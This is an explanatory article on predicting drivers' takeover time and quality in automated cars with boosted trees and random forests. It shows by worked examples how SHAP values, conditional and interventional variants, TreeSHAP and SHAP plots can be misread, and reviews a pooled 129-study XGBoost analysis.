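# What SHAP explanations of tree-based models can and cannot show about driver takeovers

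## Driver takeovers and the models that predict them

Conditional automation, which the standards body SAE International classes as Level 3, lets a car steer, accelerate and brake itself under certain conditions while the driver reads, texts or watches a film. When the car meets something it cannot handle, such as a crash in its lane or missing lane markings, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message, to tell the driver to resume control. In Level 2 cars, which are already common, the driver has to watch the road throughout and often steps in without a request.

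Drivers differ widely in how fast and how well they take over, and researchers train statistical models to predict both. Many recent models are ensembles of decision trees. These ensembles are hard to interpret directly, so researchers explain them with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the model's input variables.

### One takeover, step by step

In *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) staged a typical takeover in a driving simulator in Delft. The car drives itself along a two-lane motorway while the driver does a memory task on a screen. After an unpredictable 30 to 60 seconds, when the car is seven seconds away from two crashed vehicles, it beeps three times and shows "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. Those seven seconds are the time budget, the time between the takeover request and the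 collision or system limit.

The driver now looks up, works out what is going on, chooses a response and moves hands and feet back to the controls. The driver then begins to steer or brake deliberately, passes the wreck on the left, returns to the right lane, steadies the car and hands control back to the automation.

Takeover time runs from the request to that first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues counted an input when the steering wheel turned more than 2 degrees or a pedal moved past 10% of its range. Gold and colleagues used nearly the same threshold in 2013, and many laboratories copied it, according to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The average takeover time in the meta-analysis was 2.72 seconds. Other researchers use different endpoints. In *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, Kim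 and Jo (2026) timed the press of a button that switches to manual driving, so their times are not quite comparable with those based on steering or pedal movement.

Takeovers on real roads may also lack a common takeover request from which to measure response time. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and measured from the moment the automation switched off instead. In 65.6% of the lane-keeping and car-following takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before that moment.

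Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the driver acts after the first input. Common measures are peak braking and minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if both vehicles kept their current speeds.

### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. In experiments that compared long and short time budgets, Zhang and colleagues found an average difference of 1.35 seconds. Drivers with more time may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, while a driver with three seconds left may react at once and brake or swerve violently. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of hazard, and that a low average should not necessarily be a design target. Takeovers also vary with temperament. In *From prediction to prevention*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 44 drivers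 on simulated expressway ramps and found that aggressive drivers responded faster but drove less steadily afterwards.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk*, found that crash risk rose with takeover time and fell with longer warning. Under a fixed time budget, a driver who takes longer to get ready has less time for the manoeuvre. This is compatible with quick reactions accompanying rough driving across different situations, because urgent situations tend to produce both.

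The danger also often continues after the driver's first input. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. This is partly due to how the events were chosen, since a closing gap tends to keep closing for a moment. Still, a model that predicts takeover time perfectly could miss much of what makes a takeover dangerous.

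### How boosted trees learn

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, proposes that the car should set each time budget by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. This requires a model that can make the prediction before the car issues the takeover request.

Four invented takeovers are enough to show how such a model learns. All times are in seconds.

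| Takeover | Time budget | Phone in hand | Takeover time | Prediction after one tree | Prediction after two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | no | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | yes | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| C | 10 | no | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| D | 10 | yes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no splits that ends in a number. The smallest useful tree here splits once, on the time budget. It predicts 2.0 (the average of A and B) for short budgets and 3.6 (the average of C and D) for long ones. The training program picks this split because splitting on the phone would leave larger errors.

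Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. After the first tree, the errors are −0.2, +0.2, −0.8 and +0.8 seconds. They average −0.5 for the drivers without a phone and +0.5 for those with one, so the second tree splits on the phone. It lowers the predictions for drivers without a phone by half a second and raises the others by the same amount. Every prediction is now within 0.3 seconds of the true value.

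No further tree with a single split can improve on this. The phone delays the takeover by 0.4 seconds when the budget is short and 1.6 seconds when it is long, and a correction that ignores the budget cannot fit both. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. A tree that splits first on the budget and then on the phone captures it. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost typically add hundreds of trees with several splits each, and apply only a fraction of each correction. A random forest, the other common ensemble, grows its trees independently on random samples of the data and combines their predictions.

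With that last tree, the model reproduces all four takeover times exactly. This is little evidence that it predicts well, because it has a separate end point for every case, and B may just have been lucky that day. A fair test uses held-out data, meaning cases that were not used in training. In cross-validation, the researcher trains the model on A, B and C, predicts D, and repeats this until each case has been held out once. With more data, researchers usually hold out a tenth at a time.

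When each driver contributes several takeovers, all of one driver's takeovers should be held out of training together. Otherwise the model can score well by identifying a slow driver from that driver's other takeovers in the training data. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, held out about 13 of their 129 drivers in each round of training. Kim and Jo had 26 drivers with three takeovers each, and held out one driver at a time.

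A held-out score also needs a baseline for comparison. Du and colleagues labelled 719 of their 828 takeovers as good, so a rule that always predicts "good" is right 87% of the time. Their random forest reached 84.3%. The forest could still be useful, because the simple rule never catches a bad takeover, but accuracy alone is a poor measure here. In Kim and Jo's data, 53 of 78 takeovers took no more than four seconds, so always predicting "fast enough" is right 68% of the time, the same accuracy as XGBoost with all 21 predictors. Their random forest reached 77% with ten predictors, but they chose those ten using the same held-out scores, which probably inflates the result.

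### What the trees replaced

Earlier models were mostly regressions, in which each predictor adds its own term to a sum. Du and colleagues report that in 2018 Gold and colleagues fitted regressions to 753 takeovers, tested them on 729 from other experiments, and predicted takeover time and crash probability accurately. Regressions are also easy to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' model, holding a device multiplies takeover time by about 1.26, raising it from a baseline of 2.15 seconds to 2.71.

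The weakness of regression models is that the researcher has to specify the shape of every effect in advance. One experiment in the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues found mean takeover times of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. A straight line cannot capture that rise and fall. The researcher also has to specify interactions, in which the effect of one predictor depends on another. For example, Du and colleagues cite experiments in which a heavy mental load worsened takeovers that called for steering but not those that called for braking. A regression can include a term for each interaction, but twenty predictors make 190 pairs. Tree-based models learn curved effects and interactions from the data, if there is enough of it.

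Missing values are another reason to use XGBoost. Zhang and colleagues had to add an extra variable to their regression for each predictor that some studies did not report. XGBoost doesn't need these extra variables because it learns, at each split, which branch to send cases with missing values to.

The accuracy advantage of tree models over logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, is less clear than their popularity suggests. Du and colleagues' random forest averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for logistic regression. Their F1 scores were closer, at 63.0% and 58.8%; this measure gives little credit to a model that always predicts the common outcome. In Kim and Jo's comparison, XGBoost scored 68% and logistic regression 62%, a difference of about five takeovers. Kim and Jo also caution that boosting can fit small datasets too closely, and most takeover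 datasets are small.

But a forest is hard to interpret. Kim and Jo's best one has 100 trees, each with up to five successive splits, so it may have as many as 3,200 end points, and no single number in it gives the effect of texting.

### What current studies predict, and from what

Most current studies still use simulators. Kim and Jo predict which drivers will need more than four seconds to respond to a takeover request, because a United Nations regulation requires the car to escalate the request if the driver has not responded by then. They use only information available before the request: the driver's task (texting, drinking or watching traffic), the share of time spent looking at the road, age, and questionnaire answers about driving habits. Du and colleagues predict good or bad performance from heart rate, skin response and gaze in the seconds before the request, along with traffic,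 scenario and time budget. Shao and colleagues predict takeover time from driving style, driving risk and a measure of mental workload derived from eye movements.

The scenario may matter more than any of the sensor readings. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured skin response, heart rhythm and brain activity while drivers met either a pedestrian or a crash site, with or without a distracting task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and the distracting tasks had smaller effects on control of the car. Any ranking of predictors from a simulator study depends on what the experimenter chose to vary, because a predictor can only rank high if it varies in the data.

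### Three questions about one ranking

If SHAP ranks "phone in hand" first, a reader could conclude that the model relies on that feature, that drivers holding phones were slower to take over in the data, or that taking the phones away would make drivers take over faster. These are different claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

What a model uses depends partly on how researchers built it. In their 2025 experiment, Liang and colleagues dropped years of driving from the predictors because it was too closely tied to age, so we can't conclude anything about experienced drivers from its absence in the model.

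One question about drivers is which measurements are associated with slow takeovers in the data. The answer is useful for a warning system, which can use heart rate as a predictor whatever the reason for the link. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles* that the reason is often unknown. Heart rate might relate to takeovers directly, or only because mental workload affects both. If workload explains the link, lowering heart rate without reducing workload would not speed up takeovers.

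The most direct evidence of what affects takeovers comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the rest constant. Such experiments exist for handheld devices, and Zhang and colleagues found that the device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Comparisons between studies also linked handheld devices to slower takeovers, so the association and the effect agree in direction.

A predictor's association with takeover time can differ from its causal effect, and one reason is confounding. A confounder influences both a predictor and the outcome, and so creates or distorts the association between them. Across Zhang and colleagues' studies, situations that demanded a complex response went with slightly shorter takeover times, although complex decisions ought to take longer. The likely confounder is urgency. A sudden obstacle forces the driver to choose between braking and steering,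 and it also makes the driver act sooner. The association is therefore not evidence that making takeovers more complex would speed them up.

A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest that driver traits act through mediators. An anxious driver may feel less spare capacity, which is the gap between what drivers think they can manage and what they think the task demands, and may therefore take over later. If a model contains both variables, SHAP could attribute most of this effect to spare capacity and almost none to anxiety, even if a calmer driver would take over sooner. It is uncertain whether this happened in their experiment. Thirteen traits on their own explained only about 1% of the variation in takeover time, so there was little effect for spare capacity to mediate.

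Confounders and mediators can look identical in a dataset, since each correlates with both the predictor and the outcome. To estimate the full effect of a predictor, the analyst has to adjust for its confounders but not its mediators. Boosting does not distinguish between them, because it uses whatever variables reduce the error.

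## How SHAP values are computed for a tree model

SHAP explains a trained model's predictions one at a time. It divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction, called the base value, among the predictors. Each predictor's share is its SHAP value. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley used game theory to work out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied his solution to predictions under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

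### One prediction divided by hand

Suppose a model predicts takeover time from two yes-or-no predictors. U is 1 if the situation is urgent, and H is 1 if the driver is holding a device. The model makes these predictions, in seconds:

| | No device (H = 0) | Device (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not urgent (U = 0) | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Urgent (U = 1) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the base value is 2.85 seconds. For a driver holding a device in an urgent situation, the model predicts 2.4 seconds, 0.45 seconds below the base value.

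We can divide the −0.45 by starting at the base value and revealing the predictors one at a time. Revealing urgency first lowers the expected value from 2.85 to 2.2 (the average of 2.0 and 2.4), a change of −0.65. Revealing the device then raises it to 2.4, a change of +0.2. In the opposite order, the device raises the expected value from 2.85 to 3.2 (the average of 4.0 and 2.4), a change of +0.35, and urgency then lowers it to 2.4, a change of −0.8. There is no reason to prefer either order, so Shapley's solution averages each predictor's two changes, which gives −0.725 for urgency (U) and +0.275 for the device (H).

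The same procedure works for any number of predictors. Let v(S) be the prediction to expect from knowing only the values of the predictors in a set S. In a model with n predictors, the SHAP value of predictor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of predictors in S. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in the expected prediction when i joins the set. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two predictors it is always 1/2. With three, it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two.

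Researchers often justify SHAP by its mathematical guarantees. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021), for example, names local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the base value and the SHAP values add up to the prediction, which here gives 2.85 − 0.725 + 0.275 = 2.4. Missingness means that a predictor has a SHAP value of zero if adding it to a set never changes v. Consistency means that if a change to the model makes a predictor add at least as much to v for every set as before, that predictor's SHAP value can't fall.

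These guarantees follow from properties of Shapley's solution, as Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) explain in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*. Shapley proved that only one rule shares out the full amount, gives nothing to participants who add nothing, treats interchangeable participants alike and produces shares that add up across separate games. The guarantees concern v, but a model only makes predictions from complete inputs, so the analyst has to define v by deciding what prediction to expect when some values are missing. The guarantees hold whatever the analyst decides.

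### What happens when the driver puts the device down

The model predicts that this driver would be 0.4 seconds faster without the device, taking 2.0 seconds instead of 2.4. The SHAP value of +0.275 is therefore not the predicted change in time from removing the device.

The numbers differ because a SHAP value compares the prediction when H is known with the prediction when H is unknown, rather than with the prediction for a driver who has no device. When H is unknown, the driver has a device half the time, so removing H changes the prediction by only half as much as setting H = 0. In an urgent situation, the change is 0.2, half of the device's effect of 0.4. If the urgency is also unknown, the change is 0.35, half of the device's average effect of 0.7. The SHAP value is the average of these two changes, 0.275.

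Putting the device down also changes the SHAP value of urgency, although the situation is as urgent as before. The SHAP value of H goes from +0.275 to −0.275, a change of −0.55, and that of U goes from −0.725 to −0.575, a change of +0.15. The two changes sum to −0.4. An analyst who looks only at H would miss the change in U.

The value of U moves because the two predictors interact. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, introduced SHAP interaction values to separate interactions from main effects. On its own, urgency moves the expectation by −0.65 and the device moves it by +0.35, which adds up to −0.3. Knowing both moves it by −0.45. The remaining −0.15 is the interaction. With more predictors, the method takes the same difference,

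v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

and averages it over all sets S of the other predictors. It assigns half of the result to each member of the pair. The SHAP documentation describes the output as a matrix with main effects on the diagonal, in which each row adds up to one predictor's ordinary SHAP value:

| | U | H | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | −0.65 | −0.075 | −0.725 |
| H | −0.075 | +0.35 | +0.275 |

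The interaction value of −0.15 is also easy to misread. Holding a device adds 1.0 second in ordinary situations and 0.4 seconds in urgent ones, so its effect is 0.6 seconds smaller under urgency. The interaction value is only a quarter of this difference because SHAP compares both predictors with their averages, and each comparison halves the difference.

### Conditional and interventional values

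When a value was unknown, the expected prediction was easy to define in the example so far because urgency and device use were unrelated. Most real predictors are related, and then there are at least two reasonable ways to define it.

A simpler model predicts 3 seconds if U = 0 and 2 seconds if U = 1, and the two values of U are equally common. The data also contain V, which records whether the car vibrated the driver's seat, but the model does not use it. The car vibrates the seat mostly in urgent situations, so V equals U in 90% of takeovers, whether U is 0 or 1.

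Now suppose V = 1 and U is unknown. The conditional approach fills in U from the takeovers in which V was also 1. U is 1 in 90% of these, so the expected prediction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 seconds. The interventional approach fills in U from all takeovers, whatever their value of V, and arrives at 2.5. For a takeover with U = V = 1, this leads to different explanations of the same prediction:

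| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with nothing known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Expected with only U known | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected with only V known | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Expected with both known | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SHAP value of U | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| SHAP value of V | −0.2 | 0 |

Both explanations add up to −0.5, so both have local accuracy, and the software's routine check that the values sum to the prediction cannot distinguish them. The −0.2 for V is also consistent with the missingness guarantee, because adding V to the empty set changes the conditional v.

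Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that −0.2 is the wrong answer. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, so they would measure the effect of one input by setting it by hand, and setting V by hand leaves U unchanged. In their own, more extreme example, two inputs are always equal and the model returns one of them, yet the conditional method gives half of the credit to the other. They also note that Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional values and used the interventional calculation only as an approximation, because it is easier. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional calculation is the right one, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional values make SHAP worse.

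They support this with simulations on linear models, in which the interventional values came closer to each predictor's true contribution. This is weak evidence, because they define the true contribution as the predictor's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is also the interventional value for a linear model. Their conceptual argument is better. The model does not use V, so an explanation of what the model does should give V no credit.

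But researchers often care more about the world than about the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they give an example for each option.

In the first example, the model belongs to a bank. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loans from the site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the predictors by SHAP value and replaced the values of up to ten of them with the average, one at a time from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. Interventional values are therefore more useful to a rejected applicant who wants a different answer from this bank, because the conditional ranking wastes some of the applicant's effort on predictors that the bank's model ignores. The experiment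 measured only the predicted risk, so it doesn't show how to become a more reliable borrower.

In the other example, from biology, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few predictors from each correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking because they gave credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, since a different model might have fitted equally well with different genes.

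However, Chen and colleagues did about as well with interventional values once they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weight over correlated predictors. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the conditional values took six hours. For someone who wants to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore be more practical than computing conditional values. They tested only linear models, so it is unclear how far this applies to boosted trees.

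Conditional values can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on an input it leaves out. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that did not include body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under conditional values because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. An auditor might want to know this if the excluded predictor were something like ethnicity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a standing dispute over such cases. Some researchers want explanations to reveal indirect influence, and others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the model does not use.

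Kumar and colleagues also think both approaches have serious technical problems. Conditional values require a further model of how all the predictors vary together, which is hard to estimate from takeover data that may contain fewer than a hundred cases. Interventional values require no such model, but they combine predictor values that never occur together. With Kim and Jo's predictors, for instance, an interventional calculation will include the predicted takeover time for a driver who is texting but hardly looks away from the road. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, warn that predictions for such combinations are very uncertain because the training data contain few or no similar cases. They advise researchers to check how strongly the predictors depend on each other, using measures that also detect nonlinear relationships,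 and to interpret dependent predictors jointly.

They also warn against treating the two versions of a measure as interchangeable. In a random forest that predicts bike rentals, they measured how much the error grew when they shuffled the values of one predictor. Temperature scored 729. When they shuffled it in a way that preserved its relationship with the other predictors, it scored 285, because the forest could still use apparent temperature, which had a correlation of 0.992 with temperature. Humidity's score hardly changed. These scores are not SHAP values, but the same warning applies to SHAP. The two versions measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one a ranking uses.

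Interventional values are the natural choice for describing what a takeover model relies on, while conditional values come closer to describing the drivers in the data. Neither shows whether vibrating the seat makes drivers respond faster. The conditional −0.2 could arise because urgent situations come with vibration. The interventional 0 doesn't rule out an effect, because vibration could be the reason drivers respond faster in urgent situations, and the model would still need only U. The word "interventional" is unfortunate because the intervention changes an input to the model, not what happens to the driver. Causal versions of SHAP are meant to address this by adding assumptions about what causes what.

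### How TreeSHAP does the calculation

Applying Shapley's formula directly means calculating v for every possible set of predictors. Two predictors make four sets, and the 21 predictors in Kim and Jo's model make 2,097,152. For most types of model, analysts have to approximate the SHAP values by sampling some of the sets. For trees, Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values quickly. It has two modes, which define v differently.

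The path-dependent mode uses only the tree and the number of training cases that went down each branch. To find v(S), it sends the case down the tree. At a split on a predictor in S, it follows the branch that fits the case. At a split on any other predictor, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training cases that went down it.

The table shows this for the same driver as before (U = 1, H = 1) and a tree that splits on urgency and then on the device. Each end point contributes its prediction times the weight with which the case reaches it.

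| End point | Prediction | v, nothing known | v, U known | v, H known | v, both known | Part of U's SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0, H = 0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| U = 0, H = 1 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.500 |
| U = 1, H = 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | +0.250 |
| U = 1, H = 1 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.40 | +0.900 |
| Total | | 2.85 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 2.40 | −0.725 |

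The totals are the expected predictions calculated by hand. The last column shows the result of applying Shapley's formula to each row separately. For example, the value for the end point with U = 1 and H = 1 is half of (1.2 − 0.6) plus half of (2.4 − 1.2), or 0.9. TreeSHAP can work through the end points separately because Shapley values are additive: when a prediction is a sum of parts, its Shapley values can be found by adding those of the parts. For the same reason, it can explain each tree in the ensemble separately and add the results.

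This saves most of the work, since only the predictors on the path to an end point matter at that end point. TreeSHAP saves more by not listing the sets. The factor in Shapley's formula depends only on the size of a set, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each size and updates these totals at every split. If T is the number of trees, L the largest number of end points in a tree and D the largest number of successive splits, the running time grows with T × L × D². For Kim and Jo's best forest, that is about 80,000 steps per takeover (100 × 32 × 5²). Going through every set of its ten predictors would take about 3.3 million steps, and every set of all 21 predictors would take 6.7 billion.

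The interventional mode replaces the branch counts with a background dataset, usually a sample of the training data. It compares the case with one background case at a time. Predictors in S keep the case's own values, and all others take the background case's values. Where the two cases take different branches at a split, one branch can be reached only by sets that contain the split's predictor, and the other only by sets that don't. Each background case therefore needs only one pass through the tree, and the running time grows with T × R × L, where R is the number of background cases. The documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 background cases.

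With the four possible drivers as the background, the driver with U = 1 and H = 1 gets these values:

| Background driver | Prediction for that driver | SHAP value of U | SHAP value of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent, no device | 3.0 | −1.3 | +0.7 |
| Not urgent, device | 4.0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Urgent, no device | 2.0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Urgent, device | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.85 | −0.725 | +0.275 |

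The +0.275 is an average over four comparisons. In two of them the other driver also holds a device, so H contributes zero. The comparison with a driver in an equally urgent situation without a device gives +0.4, the change from putting the device down. An analyst can get that number by using only this driver as the background. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, a 2025 paper on faster SHAP algorithms, calls this baseline SHAP and lists it as one of three commonly used variants, with path-dependent and background SHAP.

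### The same predictions with different explanations

Both modes give −0.725 here because U and H are independent. A weakness of the path-dependent mode is that its values depend on how the tree arranges its splits when predictors are related.

In the model with the vibrating seat, for example, a tree needs only one split, on U, to produce the predictions. V does not appear in this tree, so its path-dependent value is 0. A second tree could split on V first and then on U on both sides, and make the same prediction for every driver. If V = 1 and U is unknown, this tree gives 2 seconds with weight 0.9 and 3 seconds with weight 0.1, for a weighted average of 2.1 seconds, and V gets a value of −0.2. The path-dependent mode therefore gives the interventional value for the first tree and the conditional value for the second, although both trees make the same predictions.

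Filom and colleagues construct a similar pair of trees and find that the top-ranked predictor differs between them for a considerable part of the data. They conclude that path-dependent values estimate neither the conditional nor the interventional values, however large the dataset. A proof in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) contains a more extreme case, in which two trees make identical predictions but a predictor's value is positive for one and negative for the other. These constructed examples don't establish how large the discrepancy is in a typical takeover model. It should be small where an experimenter varied the predictors independently, and larger for correlated measurements, such as several summaries of the same eye movements. This discrepancy is in addition to the instability from retraining a model on slightly different data.

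Interventional values do not have this problem, because they depend only on the predictions. Even so, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used in practice, because it is fast and needs no background data. Their algorithm calculates the same path-dependent values up to 10.6 times faster on ordinary processors, and pairwise interactions up to 58 times faster. It is replacing TreeSHAP inside XGBoost, so the path-dependent variant will probably stay common.

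Many users may not know which mode they have used. Since version 0.47, the SHAP package defaults to the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and to the path-dependent mode otherwise. If an article mentions only "TreeSHAP", readers cannot tell which mode was used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to such assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. In takeover studies, even just stating the mode, the background data and the unit of the values would help.

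Many studies predict categories, such as good or bad takeovers, and the unit of the SHAP values then depends on the model. For a yes-or-no outcome, an XGBoost model's SHAP values are by default in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". A value of +0.5 raises a probability of 50% to about 62%, but one of 5% only to about 8%. SHAP values for scikit-learn's random forests are on a probability scale, so they are not directly comparable with those for an XGBoost model, even when both models predict the same thing.

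### Four ways to plot the values

A single-prediction plot starts at the base value and adds a bar or arrow for each predictor until it reaches the prediction. For the driver with the device, the plot would start at 2.85, go down by 0.725 for urgency and up by 0.275 for the device, and end at 2.4. This type of plot shows what SHAP calculates most directly, but it is also the easiest to misread as a list of things the driver could change.

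Lundberg and colleagues combined the explanations of many cases into further plots. A bar plot ranks the predictors by their mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of the values, ignoring sign. In the example with four equally common combinations, the values of U are +0.575 and +0.725 without urgency, and −0.575 and −0.725 with it. Its mean absolute value is 0.65, and that of H is 0.35. Most statements that a predictor was "the most important" are based on this number. It doesn't show direction, so a predictor with a long bar can speed drivers up, slow them down or do both.

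A summary plot shows the direction of each predictor's contribution to the prediction. Each predictor has a row with one dot per case, positioned by its SHAP value and coloured by the predictor's value. In the row for H, drivers with a device would form clusters at +0.275 and +0.425, and drivers without one at −0.275 and −0.425.

A dependence plot shows a single predictor, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. For a predictor like time budget, this can reveal a curve or a threshold. Cases with the same predictor value can have different SHAP values, as they do here for H, and this vertical spread is a sign of interaction. Colouring the dots by U would separate them, with the urgent cases closer to zero. The plot makes the device's effect look more uniform than it is in the model, because half of the interaction is included in the SHAP values of urgency.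 The dots with and without the device are 0.55 apart among urgent cases and 0.85 apart among the others, while the model's predictions differ by 0.4 and 1.0 respectively.

### Rare conditions rank low

Mean absolute SHAP depends on both the size of an effect and how common the condition is. For example, a model might add up its effects without interactions, with sleeping drivers taking 5 seconds longer to take over and drivers holding a device taking 0.5 seconds longer. In the data, 2% of the drivers are asleep and half hold a device.

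Sleep adds 0.1 seconds to the average prediction (2% of 5 seconds), so a sleeping driver gets a SHAP value of +4.9 for sleep and everyone else gets −0.1. The mean absolute value is 0.02 × 4.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.196. For the device, the values are +0.25 and −0.25, so the mean absolute value is 0.25. The device ranks above sleep by this measure, although its effect is a tenth of the size.

More generally, a yes-or-no predictor in an additive model has a mean absolute SHAP value of 2 × b × p × (1 − p), where b is the size of its effect and p is the proportion of cases that have the condition. Sleep would rank above the device if more than about 2.6% of the drivers were asleep. Lundberg and colleagues recommend the summary plot because it shows the size of an effect separately from how common it is. The sleeping drivers would appear there as a few dots far to the right of all the others.

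The device's score may be as high as 0.25 because the experimenter gave a device to half of the drivers. If the effect were the same but only 10% of takeovers involved a device, the score would be 0.09, well below that of sleep.

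## Takeover times pooled from 129 studies

In *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) trained XGBoost on data from the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. They used SHAP to rank predictors, plot main effects, look for interactions and explain individual predictions. Zhang and colleagues had analysed the data with more traditional methods, so readers can check many of the SHAP explanations against that earlier analysis.

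### What one row contains

Each row of the data is the average takeover time of a group of drivers in one experimental condition, for example texting with seven seconds' warning. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 such averages from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, or about four per study. A group of 20 drivers counts as much as a group of 100. Only five of the studies used a real car, and Liang and colleagues note in their review that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

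Ayoub and colleagues removed the longest average, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. It came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so it is probably a real response to a very long time budget. The remaining 519 averages range from 0.69 to 8.70 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues described each condition with 18 variables, which cover the drivers' mean age, the level of automation, the simulator, the type of alert, the task the drivers were doing, and the situation on the road. Ayoub and colleagues merged two of them, the time budget to a collision and the time budget to other limits such as missing lane markings, leaving 17 predictors.

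Average takeover times don't show the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without time pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The average is still informative because groups with longer average times also had more variable times (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). But a driver who never responded has no takeover time and is left out of the average, which makes some conditions look safer than they were. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that collisions depend on individual times and present their model as a baseline that later work could adapt to individual drivers.

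### Seven predictors and their error

Ayoub and colleagues ranked the predictors by SHAP value and then trained XGBoost on the top one, the top two and so on, until the error stopped falling. They measured the error by ten-fold cross-validation, which they repeated 100 times with different random splits. The error was lowest with seven predictors:

| Predictor added | Error with all predictors so far (s) | Main effect on predicted takeover time |
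|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.119 | Shorter when urgency is higher |
| Time budget | 0.965 | Longer when the budget is longer |
| Mean age of the group | 0.851 | Rises until 45, then falls |
| Handheld device | 0.828 | Longer with a device |
| Visual alert | 0.826 | Longer with a visual alert |
| Simulator fidelity | 0.808 | Shorter in high-fidelity simulators |
| Other road users | 0.806 | Longer when the driver has to consider them |

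The error is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It gives extra weight to large mistakes. Always predicting the overall average would give an RMSE of about 1.24 seconds, the standard deviation of the 519 averages. The first three predictors account for about nine tenths of the improvement over that baseline, and the last four together lower the error by only 0.045 seconds.

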